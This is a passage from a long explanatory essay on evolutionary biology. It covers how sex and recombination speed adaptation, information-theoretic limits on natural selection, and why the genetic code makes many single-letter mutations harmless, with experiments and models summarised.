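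A small population would be unlikely to get near the limit. With 10,000 genomes and mutations that each give a 1% advantage, even the baseline rate reaches 17.5 only if about one newborn in 11 carries a new beneficial mutation. In such a population, the shortage of beneficial mutations is likely to matter more than interference between them. Weissman and Hallatschek (2013), in *The rate of adaptation in large sexual populations with linear chromosomes*, likewise think that many species that always reproduce sexually with a partner recombine enough to make this interference negligible.

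The rate can also exceed the formula's limit. In simulations, it kept rising above one half, though very slowly. Weissman and Hallatschek explain this by treating the genome as a series of short stretches that each evolve almost as if they were asexual, while recombination keeps them nearly independent. For a million genomes, a 5% advantage and one new beneficial mutation for every ten crossovers, their formula gives about four substitutions per Morgan per generation, eight times the nominal limit. The baseline rate in that case is 10,000. Making the population ten times larger would raise the actual rate by only about 20%.

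When interference is this strong, the rate of adaptation is roughly proportional to the amount of recombination. If mutations give an advantage of about 1%, the nearly asexual stretches are at most a few tenths of a centimorgan long, so a human-sized genome would contain more than ten thousand of them, while a fully asexual genome is a single stretch. The number of stretches indicates how many parts of a genome selection could improve in parallel. It is not an estimate of the speed-up, which also depends on whether there are enough beneficial mutations for selection to act on in every stretch.

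Even rare sex might speed adaptation. Using laboratory measurements from yeast, Weissman and Hallatschek estimate that recombination starts to matter once about one generation in 25,000 is sexual.

Weissman and Barton describe their model as a best case. It has an endless supply of beneficial mutations, no harmful ones, and a population in which any individual can mate with any other. Harmful mutations elsewhere in the genome reduce a beneficial mutation's chance of spreading, and Weissman and Barton expect that dividing a population into separate groups would increase interference. The model also leaves out variants already present before the environment changed, which can let a population adapt without waiting for new mutations.

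The model also assumes that each mutation gives the same proportional benefit in every genome. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (McDonald, 2019) reports that in microbial experiments, the same mutation usually helps less in a genome that is already well adapted. Combining many beneficial mutations would then raise fitness less than the model implies.

### Gene transfer in bacteria

Bacteria reproduce by dividing, without sex, but they can still recombine. A cell can take up DNA from its surroundings, receive it from a virus, or receive it from another cell through a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that can move between cells. The recipient typically replaces a short stretch of its own chromosome with the incoming DNA. This gene transfer can reduce clonal interference in the same way as sex, but Weissman and Barton's limit does not apply to it because the limit assumes crossovers along a chromosome.

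Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, tested this in *E. coli*. He gave some bacteria a plasmid that can transfer parts of the chromosome and gave others a version with the transfer gene disabled. If recombination works by reducing competition between beneficial mutations, it should help more when those mutations are more common, so he also varied the mutation rate. He did this by using strains with and without a DNA repair gene whose loss raises the rate about thirtyfold. Eight populations of each of the four combinations evolved for 1,000 generations.

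At the high mutation rate, fitness rose by about 43% with recombination and 32% without it. At the low rate, it rose by about 32% with recombination and 29% without it. Recombination therefore increased the gain by about a third at the high rate and a tenth at the low rate. The roughly threefold figure in Cooper's summary compares the benefit of recombination at the two mutation rates, not how fast bacteria adapted with and without it.

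Cooper then followed mutations in *spoT*, the same gene that helped the eventual winners in the experiment by Woods and colleagues. In the high-mutation populations where a *spoT* mutation took over, it went from first detection to complete takeover in an average of 300 generations with recombination and 900 without. In the two populations without recombination, cells with the mutation started out 3.4% and 4.6% fitter than cells without it, but later became 2.6% and 0.1% less fit. Their fitness relative to the original ancestor hadn't changed, but their competitors had acquired beneficial mutations of their own. This is a direct observation of clonal interference, though only a few populations contributed to the comparison.

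### Experiments with yeast and rotifers

Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, compared sexual yeast with a strain in which they had disabled two genes needed for normal recombination. Both went through the same cycles of growth and starvation, which prompts yeast to form spores, so these conditions could not explain any difference between them. The experiment lasted about 300 generations, and the sexual populations went through 11 rounds of sex.

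In a comfortable environment, neither the sexual nor the asexual populations became measurably fitter. In hot, salty conditions, the sexual populations ended about 67% fitter than the ancestor and the asexual ones about 6% fitter. The uncertainty on the asexual figure was 28 percentage points either way, so the elevenfold ratio between the two gains means little. There were only three populations of each type, their fitness swung widely during the experiment, and one sexual population died out repeatedly until the researchers abandoned it. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because the sexual populations were consistently fitter than the asexual ones from generation 225 onward.

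Gray and Goddard also raised the mutation rate about tenfold in half of the populations. Under stress, this seemed to hold back the asexual populations but not the sexual ones. If sex only brought good mutations together, extra mutations should not have made asexual populations worse off. More likely, sex also separated good mutations from harmful ones.

In a larger yeast experiment, Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai tracked individual mutations. Six sexual populations and twelve asexual ones, each with about 100,000 cells, evolved for roughly 1,000 generations, and the sexual ones mated every 90 generations. The sexual populations adapted significantly faster, even though far fewer mutations took over in them. The researchers sequenced four populations of each kind. Of the mutations that became common enough to detect, 27 out of 167 took over in the sexual populations, compared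 with 143 out of 183 in the asexual ones.

The difference comes from hitchhiking. In the asexual populations, groups of mutations rose and fell together, and some clearly harmful ones took over along with beneficial ones. The researchers found no harmful mutation that took over in a sexual population. Goddard points out that the researchers mainly examined changes to single letters of DNA, in yeast with one set of chromosomes living in a simple environment. Most sexual species have two sets, and most environments are more complicated.

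Sex can also combine beneficial variants that already exist. Scheuerl and Stelzer (2017), in *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci*, studied rotifers, tiny aquatic animals that alternate between asexual and sexual reproduction. Some of their populations had adapted to scarce food and others to salty water. They put each kind, and a half-and-half mixture of the two, into water that was both salty and short of food. Over 60 days, which included three or four sexual generations, only the mixture improved. All the populations had similar amounts of sex, so sex evidently helped only when there were useful variants to combine.

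Existing variation may account for much of the adaptation in sexual populations. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of yeast experiments, concludes that existing variants respond to selection first and that new beneficial mutations are not the main driver. In one such experiment, Linder, Zabanavar and colleagues started from a mixture of 18 yeast strains and exposed populations to different chemicals for about 200 generations (*Adaptation in Outbred Sexual Yeast is Repeatable, Polygenic and Favors Rare Haplotypes*, 2022). Those that remained sexual ended up growing roughly three to seven times as fast in the six stressful chemicals used for the main analysis. Other yeast experiments with less variation or no recombination have usually found much smaller gains, but they also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to sex.

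### More recombination or less

Increasing recombination in a sexual population can have a different effect from introducing sex to an asexual one. *Recombination accelerates adaptation across genetic architectures and demographic histories* (Akopyan, Armstrong and Samuk, 2026) simulated populations colonising a new environment and varied the recombination rate eightfold. Higher rates shortened the time to reach the new optimum by only 2–15%, and the benefit was smaller in populations that had shrunk. Weissman and Hallatschek's near-proportional relationship would give a much bigger effect, but it applies only under strong interference. A plausible explanation is that once a population recombines regularly, other things limit its adaptation, such as how many useful variants it has and how strongly selection favours them.

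Epistasis might also spoil the benefit, because recombination breaks up combinations of mutations that work well together. *Recombination Accelerates Adaptation on a Large-Scale Empirical Fitness Landscape in HIV-1* tested this with simulated viruses on a landscape based on data from real HIV. Recombination still accelerated adaptation substantially for both kinds of starting sequence tested. It did so by increasing the differences in fitness between viruses, which made selection more effective.

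The direct comparisons suggest that adding recombination gives a real but usually modest advantage over mutation alone in the laboratory. In Cooper's, the easiest to interpret, the extra gain was between a tenth and a third. These experiments used populations of about 100,000 and lasted no more than about 1,000 generations. Theory predicts a larger advantage where many more beneficial mutations compete. Nobody has measured the speed-up over millions of years.

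### The costs of sex

Faster adaptation alone doesn't easily explain why sex is so common, because asexual females can multiply twice as fast as sexual ones. Suppose every female in a species raises two offspring and males contribute nothing but sperm. A sexual female has one daughter on average, while an asexual female has two. Asexual females therefore double in number relative to sexual ones every generation, and the descendants of a single asexual mutant among a million females would make up half the population after about 20 generations. A mutation with a 2% advantage needs 35 generations to double once relative to its competitors.

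This disadvantage of producing males is smaller if fathers help raise the young, and it does not apply to yeast, whose two mating types contribute equally. Other disadvantages of sex are more general. Finding a mate takes time and can expose an animal to predators and infections. The cell division that sex requires to produce eggs, sperm or spores is slower than ordinary division. Recombination also breaks up gene combinations that succeeded in the parents. Melián, Alonso and colleagues (2012) note in *Does Sex Speed Up Evolutionary Rate and Increase Biodiversity?* that sex can even slow evolution in some circumstances, for example by removing major genome rearrangements.

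Linder and colleagues encountered these costs by accident. They had designed their weekly procedure to force the yeast to mate, but about half of the 221 populations they sequenced evolved "cheaters" that survived it and apparently reproduced asexually. Cheaters were more common in chemicals that made the yeast grow slowly. Linder and colleagues suggest that under very strong selection, a single mutation with a large benefit can spread despite its side effects, before sex can combine many mutations with smaller benefits.

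Desai told Harvard Magazine (*Why Sex Succeeds*, 2016) that researchers still needed to weigh the advantages his team had demonstrated against the disadvantages of sex. The review *The Origin and the Adaptive Function of Genetic Recombination in Sexual Reproduction* describes the benefit of the variation produced by recombination as small but clear. It also cites the biologist Sarah Otto's account of many mathematical models in which the benefit was too small to outweigh the disadvantages.

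### Why sex evolved and why it persists

The explanation closest to Fisher and Muller's argument is that selection favours sex because it reduces interference between genes and so speeds adaptation. But recombination tends to separate a gene that increases recombination from the good combinations it helps create, much as it separates mutators from the mutations they cause in sexual species. Weissman and Hallatschek's model supports the idea that recombination speeds adaptation, but they did not test whether selection would favour a gene that increases it. Scheuerl and Stelzer estimated that selection in their rotifers was probably strong enough to favour such a gene, provided it was close to the beneficial variants on the chromosome.

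Sex might instead persist because it helps remove harmful mutations. In one version of this theory, that benefit can outweigh a twofold disadvantage, but Gray and Goddard explain that this requires each genome to gain more than one new harmful mutation per generation, and each additional harmful mutation to do more damage than the last. Few species seem to meet both conditions. If the theory were right, faster adaptation would be largely a by-product, because sex would be beneficial even in a population already perfectly adapted.

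Parasites could make sexual recombination beneficial sooner. They tend to evolve ways of attacking the most common kinds of host, so parents gain by having offspring with unusual combinations of genes. Because this variety helps within a few generations, its benefit can more easily outweigh the disadvantages of recombination. Selection would then favour recombination partly because it speeds adaptation to parasites, while faster adaptation to a new climate or food would be a by-product.

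Recombination may have begun as a way to repair DNA. Cells can fix broken DNA by copying the missing information from a matching chromosome, and they use much of the same machinery to make crossovers. If early cells recombined because it helped them survive DNA damage, the new gene combinations were originally a side effect.

Goddard mentions the possibility that parasitic DNA started sex by making cells fuse. Fusion would give this DNA new genomes to copy itself into, so it would benefit even if its host did not. Faster adaptation would then also be a by-product of sex. Few experiments have tested this idea.

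Lineage selection could help preserve sex, however sex originated. Asexual species arise repeatedly, but few are old, and *Variation in phenotype, genotype, and somatic diversity among asexual Schmidtea mediterranea planarians* suggests that their long-term disadvantages may be the reason. If asexual species tend to die out when conditions change, most surviving species will be sexual, even though asexual reproduction often outcompetes sexual reproduction at first. However, *Stepwise emergence of recombination suppression precedes fissiparous asexuality* cites some ancient asexual lineages that remove harmful mutations at least as well as their sexual relatives do.

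These explanations are compatible, and the forces that started sex may differ from those that maintain it. DNA repair or parasitic DNA could have produced the first recombination as a by-product, and selection could have kept it later partly because it sped up adaptation.

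## How many bits of information selection can add per generation

No experiment can follow recombination over millions of years, so several theorists have calculated the maximum amount of information selection can add to a genome in one generation, and whether sex raises it.

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Each bit halves the possibilities, so it takes two bits to specify one of the four DNA letters. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how unlikely it would be to arise by chance. A sequence that would turn up once in 1,024 random tries contains ten bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

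Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, counts information in traits instead. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection eventually makes all the eyes blue, the species has gained one bit. It also gains one bit if selection halves the spread of body weights around the average.

### The one-bit limit

Worden first published his limit in 1995, and the 2022 paper defends it. If each pair of parents has N offspring, the limit is:

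maximum gain ≈ log₂(N/2) bits per generation

In a population of constant size, an average of two of each pair's N offspring survive to replace their parents. Selection can therefore reduce the number of offspring by a factor of at most N/2, and each halving adds one bit. With four offspring per pair, the maximum is one bit per generation, and with 16 it is three. Real populations should gain less, since many deaths are accidents unrelated to genes. Worden argues that the limit holds with or without sex, though he concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous.

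Kimura had reached a similar figure by a different method. He showed that the rate at which selection adds information is proportional to the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces a worse one. Using what he took to be a standard value for that loss, he calculated a rate of about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian period, which he put at 500 million years ago.

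Such a low limit would restrict what evolution could have built. Worden assumes about 100 million generations of animals with brains and supposes, for illustration, that brain design gained a tenth of a bit per generation. On those figures, no animal's brain could contain more than about 10 million bits of evolved design.

### MacKay's square-root result

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives to breed.

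Suppose first that each child is a copy of a single parent, apart from mutations, and that 75% of the bits are already good. A random mutation is three times as likely to spoil a good bit as to repair a bad one, so it removes half a good bit on average. With m mutations, the average child loses m/2 good bits. But mutations also make individuals differ, and keeping the fitter half raises the average by about √m good bits. One mutation per child therefore brings a net gain of half a bit. The loss grows faster than the gain, so with four mutations they cancel at two bits each, and with nine the population gets worse. MacKay estimates that with mutation alone, selection can add up to roughly one bit per generation.

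Recombination produces differences between individuals without this damage. A child that takes each bit at random from one parent or the other has, on average, as many good bits as its parents. Some children get more than their share, and others get fewer. If half of the bits in the population are good, the number per individual varies like the number of heads in G coin tosses. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is √G/2. The fitter half of such a population averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the whole, so one round of selection gains:

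0.8 × √G/2 = 0.4√G good bits

Mating then shuffles the survivors' bits, which spreads the next generation out again, and selection can repeat the step.

For a genome of 10⁸ bits, √G is 10,000. The first generation gains about 4,000 good bits, which agrees with the usual result that the gain is "of the order of √G". Later gains are somewhat smaller because the survivors resemble each other and fewer bad bits remain. A population that starts with half of its bits good needs roughly 2.5√G generations to make nearly all of them good. Mutation alone takes about G generations, even if the mutation rate is always ideal.

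To convert this into a number of individuals, we need a population size. At the start, a single good bit improves its carrier's reproduction by only about 0.02%, so in a small population chance would eliminate many of the good variants. About 100,000 parents are enough to keep nearly all of them, which means testing 200,000 newborns per generation.

| Source of variation (100,000 parents) | Generations | Individuals tested |
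|---|---|---|
| Recombination | 25,000 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Mutation alone | 100,000,000 | 2 × 10¹³ |

Adaptation is 4,000 times faster with recombination here, but how many fewer individuals it needs depends on the method it is compared with. Because of clonal interference, most individuals in a large asexual population add little to the speed of adaptation. A computer program could keep a single genome, flip one random bit at a time and undo every change that didn't help. It would finish after about 1.8 billion trials, which is fewer than the number of individuals the sexual population needs. Organisms can't search this way, because chance differences in survival would hide a 0.02% advantage in any comparison between two individuals. Natural selection needs large populations to act on such small differences, and recombination makes large populations adapt much faster.

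Two other features of the model make the gain large. One is truncation selection, meaning that the fitter half always survives. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same contrast between a square root and a single unit per generation, but only for truncation selection. If luck accounted for 99% of the variance in the score that decides survival, and genes for 1%, the first generation would gain about 400 good bits instead of 4,000.

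The other is that every good variant is already common at the start, so recombination only has to sort them. A population that has to wait for new mutations will be much slower and will face Weissman and Barton's limit on how many can spread at once.

### Why the one-bit limit was too strict

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) defines information in a way that covers both strong and weak selection. It compares the outcomes that evolution would produce with selection to those that mutation and chance alone would produce. Suppose that repeated runs of evolution would leave random letters at ten DNA sites without selection, but the same ten letters every time with it. Selection has then added 20 bits. If selection only makes some letters a little more likely, it has added a fraction of a bit at each site.

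With this definition, they prove a general limit:

maximum gain = k × population size × C

C measures how unequal the individuals' chances of reproducing are, and equals one bit if half of them breed. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction, and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents. A sexual population of 100,000 in which half the individuals breed could therefore gain up to 200,000 bits per generation, which is far more than MacKay's figure.

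The older limit is lower by a factor of roughly the population size, because Kimura and Worden in effect counted the choice of survivors once for the whole population, while selection acts separately on each parent of the next generation. Sometimes those choices are all the same. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 carries a new variant, and only that individual reproduces. The variant takes over at once, and the population gains log₂100, or 6.6 bits. C is also 6.6 bits, so the population gains one bit per unit of C, as in the older limit. Weak selection, which only slightly changes the odds that a variant will eventually take over, can add far more bits per unit of C, in the best case as many as there are individuals in the population.

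The new limit is only twice as high with sex as without it, so it can't by itself account for a 4,000-fold advantage. MacKay's calculation describes how close each kind of population gets to the limit. Clonal interference keeps an asexual population's gain far below it.

Worden also objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting, and the objection has some merit. In the first generation of the worked example, the chance that any particular bit is good rises from 50% to 50.004%. Over 10⁸ bits this makes 4,000 extra good ones, but by Hledík and colleagues' measure it is only about half a bit of information. But the information grows with the square of the bias, so later generations add much more. After 25,000 generations, selection has specified nearly all of the 10⁸ bits, an average of 4,000 per generation. The square-root result therefore holds under a stricter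 definition when averaged over the whole run.

For example, Hledík and colleagues consider a population with an effective size of 10,000 and a C of only 0.03 bits. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, enough to specify 10% of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some of the selection was probably strong, and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions could have undone earlier gains.

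### Protecting information from mutation

Selection also has to preserve the information it has already added, since mutation keeps erasing it. In the 2007 LessWrong post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit to estimate how much information a mammal's genome could hold. He assumed that it takes one death, on average, to remove one harmful mutation. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 10⁸ per generation. If selection supplies one bit per generation, he reasoned, it can protect no more than about 10⁸ letters, or 25 megabytes.

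Yudkowsky then tested the argument with a simulation, which did not give the expected result. In his program, each pair of parents had four children, and the better half of the population survived. Wei Dai, another participant, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information the population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Cutting the mutation rate to a tenth would therefore allow a hundred times as much information, whereas Yudkowsky's reasoning implied ten times. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure. He still thought that species gain about a bit per generation, arguing that "we don't actually see species gaining thousands of bits".

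The premise of one death per mutation fails in this simulation because recombination gives some individuals many more harmful mutations than others. When selection removes those individuals, each death eliminates several extra mutations.

The inverse square also appears in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins, 2008), which presents the problem as a story. Alice, a geneticist in prison, can send messages to her colleague Bob only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce in each of many generations, then releases the flies. Bob catches one, sequences its genome and decodes the message. The longest message Alice can reliably send is the most information that selection can put into a single genome and keep there.

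For a sexual population in which the better half breeds, Watkins's formula gives about 0.115/u² bits, where u is the chance that a given bit mutates in one generation. For an asexual population of n individuals, the maximum is on the order of log(n)/u. If one bit in 1,000 mutates and there are 500 individuals, that is about 115,000 bits with sex and roughly 6,000 without. An asexual population would have to be exponentially larger to match the sexual one. Watkins simplified the mathematics by letting each child draw its bits from the whole breeding population. He also ran simulations with two parents per child, and the difference between sexual and asexual populations was again large at low mutation rates.

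The sexual maximum requires a very long genome in which selection only slightly biases each bit. The information is spread thinly over many sites, so no single mutation destroys much of it. Watkins suggests that the DNA that regulates genes and development might work this way, but he does not know whether it would evolve or remain stable in that form. At mammalian mutation rates, his formula gives far more information than any real genome could hold, so something else must set the limit.

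Hledík and colleagues simulated this kind of thinly spread information. In one run, 40 individuals had 1,000 sites each, and every good variant raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per site, with a C of 0.0012 bits per generation. In simulations with 10,000 sites, populations without recombination maintained less information than populations with it for the same C. Extremely strong selection removed most of recombination's advantage because it eliminated useful variation at other sites.

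### When good variants don't add up

Worden mainly objects to MacKay's assumption that fitness is additive, meaning that each good bit adds the same amount whatever the others are. A protein's fold is not a sum of contributions from separate DNA letters. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs an enzyme for every step, so one broken enzyme can make the others useless. Worden concludes that fitness is "at the very least" a product of many terms, and that MacKay's result does not apply to any living species.

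Multiplying fitness effects weakens the result less than Worden suggests. If every good bit multiplies fitness by 1.01, the individuals with the most good bits are still the fittest, so truncation selection picks the same survivors as before and the population gains just as much. Recombination also still helps in Hledík and colleagues' simulations, which multiply the effects of good variants. There is one exception in theory. *A mathematical analysis of the evolutionary benefits of sexual reproduction* (2015) finds that sexual and asexual populations evolve identically if fitness is a product, the population is infinite and the variants start out randomly combined. Real populations are finite, so clonal interference still gives sex an advantage.

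Epistasis hinders selection more when a variant that helps in one genome is useless or harmful in another. Crow and Kimura (1965) observed in *Evolution in Sexual and Asexual Populations* that, for a given amount of variation, selection is more efficient without recombination. An asexual parent passes on its whole genome, including every combination that works, whereas a sexual parent passes on a random half. With recombination, selection can therefore make lasting use only of the part of a variant's effect that holds on average across different genomes.

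Worden illustrates his own view with a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of information and raises fitness by 20%. Since all 40 bits are very unlikely to arise together by chance, he divides the change into ten stages of four bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. One individual in 16 has the right four bits for the first stage by luck, and the descendants of these individuals take about 130 generations to make up half of the population. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, so selection adds about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden cannot think of a way for sex to speed up the spread of each stage.

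Sex doesn't need to do that if several stages can spread at the same time, as mutations A and B did in the earlier example of a million cells. Worden's calculation rules this out by assuming that each stage starts only after the one before it has finished. That assumption is reasonable if a later stage is useless until the earlier ones are in place, as might be true of the parts of a single organ, but less reasonable for changes to the eyes, liver and immune system, which can often be useful independently.

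How much can epistasis slow selection down? Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, compare the two extremes for a bacterium with 5 million DNA sites. The population starts with a random genome and fixes one beneficial mutation after another until no single change would help. Without epistasis, it reaches the best possible genome after changing about 75% of its sites, or 3.75 million. With maximal epistasis, changing any site alters the effect of every possible change elsewhere. The expected number of beneficial mutations before evolution stops is then:

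ln(3L − 1) ≈ 17, where L is 5 million

Each site has three alternative letters, so the starting genome has 15 million neighbours one mutation away. Every improvement leaves fewer neighbours that are fitter, and after about 17 steps there are usually none. The population is then on a local peak, and only about one site in 300,000 has changed.

Any further single mutation would be harmful, so selection now protects every site. Counting two bits for each protected site would give this genome 10 million bits of information, even though almost all of its letters are still the random ones it started with. Peck and Waxman therefore reject the common practice of estimating a genome's information by counting the sites that selection protects.

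Recombination would not help a population under maximal epistasis, because mixing two successful genomes would produce one whose fitness is unrelated to theirs and so almost certainly lower. Real genomes lie between the extremes. In the simulations based on HIV data, for instance, recombination sped up adaptation despite epistasis.

A simple change to MacKay's model gives a rough idea of the cases in between. Suppose the bits work only in blocks. Each block has one good and one bad version, recombination never breaks a block up, and the blocks' contributions to fitness add up. Recombination's advantage then depends on the number of blocks, not the number of bits. With 10⁸ blocks, recombination needs 4,000 times fewer generations than mutation alone. With 10,000 blocks the factor is about 40, and with 100 it is about four.

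The number of bits selection can add per generation therefore depends mainly on how many useful variants are present in the population at the same time and help more or less independently. Genome length is a poor guide to this number. Traits such as height, which depend on small contributions from thousands of variants, come closest to MacKay's assumptions, while a new organ whose parts are useless separately is closer to Worden's. Recombination has the advantage whenever many variants help independently, but nobody has measured how many do so in a typical population, and an advantage of a factor in the thousands requires millions of them.

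## The genetic code: why many single-letter errors do little harm

Recombination can only rearrange variants that mutation has already produced. The genetic code acts earlier, by determining how a changed letter in a gene affects the protein.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds that differ in size, electric charge and attraction to water. These properties make the chain fold into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. To build the chain, a cell copies the protein's gene into RNA, whose letters are A, C, G and U (in place of DNA's T), and reads the copy three letters at a time. Each group of three is a codon, and there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them. Three (UAA, UAG and UGA) are stop signals that end the chain, and the other 61 specify amino acids. The genetic code is the list of these meanings, and almost all living things share it.

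Sixty-one codons specify 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one codon. Leucine, serine and arginine have six each, while methionine and tryptophan have only one each. Codons for the same amino acid usually differ only in their third letter. This is partly because transfer RNAs, the molecules that carry amino acids and pair with codons, pair loosely at the third letter, so one transfer RNA can often pair with several codons.

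### One codon and its nine neighbours

Each of a codon's three letters can change to any of three others, so a codon has nine possible single-letter changes. The codon CUG specifies leucine, an oily amino acid common in the interior of proteins. The table gives each amino acid's polar requirement, a laboratory measure of its attraction to water. Leucine's is 4.9, and the values for the 20 amino acids range from 4.8 to 13.

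| New codon | Amino acid | Polar requirement | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUA, CUC, CUU or UUG | Leucine | 4.9 | Silent: the protein is unchanged |
| AUG | Methionine | 5.3 | Mild: also oily |
| GUG | Valine | 5.6 | Mild: also oily, slightly smaller |
| CCG | Proline | 6.6 | Damaging: bends the chain |
| CAG | Glutamine | 8.6 | Damaging: attracts water |
| CGG | Arginine | 9.1 | Damaging: large, with a positive charge |

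Of the nine possible single-letter changes to CUG, four are silent, two give a similar amino acid and three will probably do damage, though the harm depends on where in the protein the change falls. CUG is better protected than most codons. Across all 61 amino-acid codons, about a quarter of the possible changes (134 of 549) are silent. Another 23 create a stop signal, which cuts the protein short.

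The most common mutations are also among the safest. Transitions, which swap A with G or C with U, happen more often than other changes because the letters in each pair have similar shapes. At the third position of a codon, every transition is silent except those between AUA and AUG and between UGA and UGG.

### How unusual the code is

Silent changes account for only part of this robustness. The rest depends on whether neighbouring codons specify similar amino acids. To test whether other codes could do this equally well, Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, compared the natural code with a million alternatives. They kept the stop codons and the natural blocks (the sets of codons that share an amino acid) in place, but shuffled the 20 amino acids among the blocks. Every alternative therefore had the same silent changes as the natural code, so the comparison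 tested only how similar the amino acids of neighbouring codons were.

They scored each code by squaring the difference in polar requirement caused by each single-letter change and averaging the results. For CUG alone, the average is 3.9. Of the million shuffled codes, 114 had a lower overall average than the natural code.

Cells also misread correct RNA, most often at the third letter and least often at the second, and many of these mistakes are transitions. When Freeland and Hurst weighted the changes accordingly, the average for CUG fell to 0.9, because its most damaging changes are all at the second letter. Only one shuffled code now beat the natural one, hence the paper's title. They cautioned that data on misreading were limited.

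Later estimates of how the natural code compares with random ones differ enormously. In *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code* (2023), Omachi, Saito and Furusawa let almost every codon take any amino acid, so the blocks could break up. Ten billion ordinary random codes included none better than the natural one, so they needed a sampling method that concentrates on rare codes. At the other extreme, in *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability* (2024), Rozhoňová, Martí-Gómez and colleagues kept the blocks but sorted amino acids into seven chemical classes and counted how many changes stay within a class. In the natural code 38.5% do, and many shuffled codes equal or exceed that share.

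| Comparison | What varied | Measure of harm | Codes that do as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozhoňová and colleagues | Amino acids among fixed blocks | Change of chemical class | 1 in 18 |
| Freeland and Hurst, all errors equal | Amino acids among fixed blocks | Polar requirement | 1 in 8,800 |
| Freeland and Hurst, weighted errors | Amino acids among fixed blocks | Polar requirement | 1 in a million |
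| Omachi and colleagues, weighted errors | Nearly every codon | Polar requirement | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The last figure is not necessarily stronger evidence of selection. Breaking up the blocks turns many silent changes into harmful ones, so a code with intact blocks will look extraordinary beside codes without them. But *Evolution of the genetic code* (2007) argues that the blocks follow directly from the loose pairing at the third letter. If so, most of the codes that Omachi and colleagues considered were never realistic alternatives.

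A code with a single amino acid would be perfectly robust but useless, so a good code needs more than robustness. In *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026) therefore also measured how well the number of codons for each amino acid matches its share of an organism's proteins. Across 28 species, natural codes did far better than random ones on both measures. The match is hard to interpret, though. Leucine may have six codons because cells need a lot of it, or proteins may contain a lot of leucine because mutations often produce one of its six codons.

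All of these scores are based on the assumption that a larger chemical change does more harm. In *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes*, Miyachi and Ichihashi (2026) tested this with real proteins. They built ten altered codes in a test tube by assigning alanine, serine or leucine to nine codons. Under each code, they made three proteins from lightly mutated genes and from heavily mutated genes, which had about three to eight mutations each. The extra mutations reduced the proteins' activity by about the same amount under all ten codes, although the assumption predicts a greater loss under the codes with worse scores.

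The test had limited power. Only three amino acids could move, so the codes covered 18% of the range of polar-requirement scores found among a million random codes. Each measurement also averaged over many different mutants, which could hide severe effects in a few of them. A larger rearrangement might still matter, but nobody has yet shown experimentally that the natural arrangement protects proteins better than its alternatives.

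### Whether robustness helps new functions evolve

A robust genetic code, in which most mutations change a protein only slightly, could either help or hinder adaptation. Small changes to a working protein are more likely to improve it than large ones, which usually damage it. But a population that needs a large change may have to wait a long time for it.

Rozhoňová and colleagues investigated this with six sets of measurements on four proteins. Earlier experimenters had made nearly every combination of amino acids at three or four positions in each protein and measured how well each version worked. For GB1, a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies, they varied four positions, which gives 20⁴ = 160,000 possible combinations. With data this complete, a computer can translate any RNA sequence under any code and look up how well the resulting protein works. Changing the code changes which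 proteins are one mutation apart, and therefore where the peaks and valleys of the fitness landscape are, but not how well each protein works.

In the GB1 landscape, the natural code gives 115 peaks, while 100,000 shuffled codes give between 97 and 478, with a median of 231. More robust codes tend to have fewer peaks where a population could get stuck, but the correlation is only −0.14, so robustness accounts for about 2% of the variation.

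Next, they simulated adaptation. Starting from every sequence that made a working protein, the program repeatedly took the best available single-letter change until none gave any improvement. The results varied by protein:

| Protein and task | Shuffled codes with as few peaks as the natural code, or fewer | Final fitness under more robust codes |
|---|---|---|
| GB1, binding an antibody | 0.037% | Higher |
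| ParB, binding its usual DNA site | 2.3% | Very slightly lower |
| ParB, binding a related DNA site | 4.6% | Higher |
| DHFR, resisting an antibiotic | 20.5% | Lower |
| ParD3, blocking a related toxin | 32.6% | Higher |
| ParD3, blocking its usual toxin | 57.0% | No clear difference |

Each landscape covers only three or four positions, so a single mutational route can largely determine the result. For DHFR, an enzyme that bacteria need to grow, the result depended mostly on whether a single mutation could turn cysteine into aspartate or glutamate. In GB1, the link between robustness and evolvability grew stronger as the number of positions rose from two to four, and it might be stronger still in whole proteins. The link was also stronger when robustness was defined by swaps between amino acids that are interchangeable in the particular protein, rather than just chemically similar in general.

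The natural code did well in these simulations but was not exceptional. In five of the six landscapes, it led to higher average fitness than 85% of the shuffled codes. Rozhoňová and colleagues also tried all 194,481 ways of reassigning four small groups of codons, seven codons in total. Twenty of these codes, not including the natural code, ranked in the top quarter for every landscape. Metzger (2024) suggests in a commentary on the work, *Genetic code robustness and protein evolvability are correlated and protein-specific*, that the natural code may have been "simply good enough".

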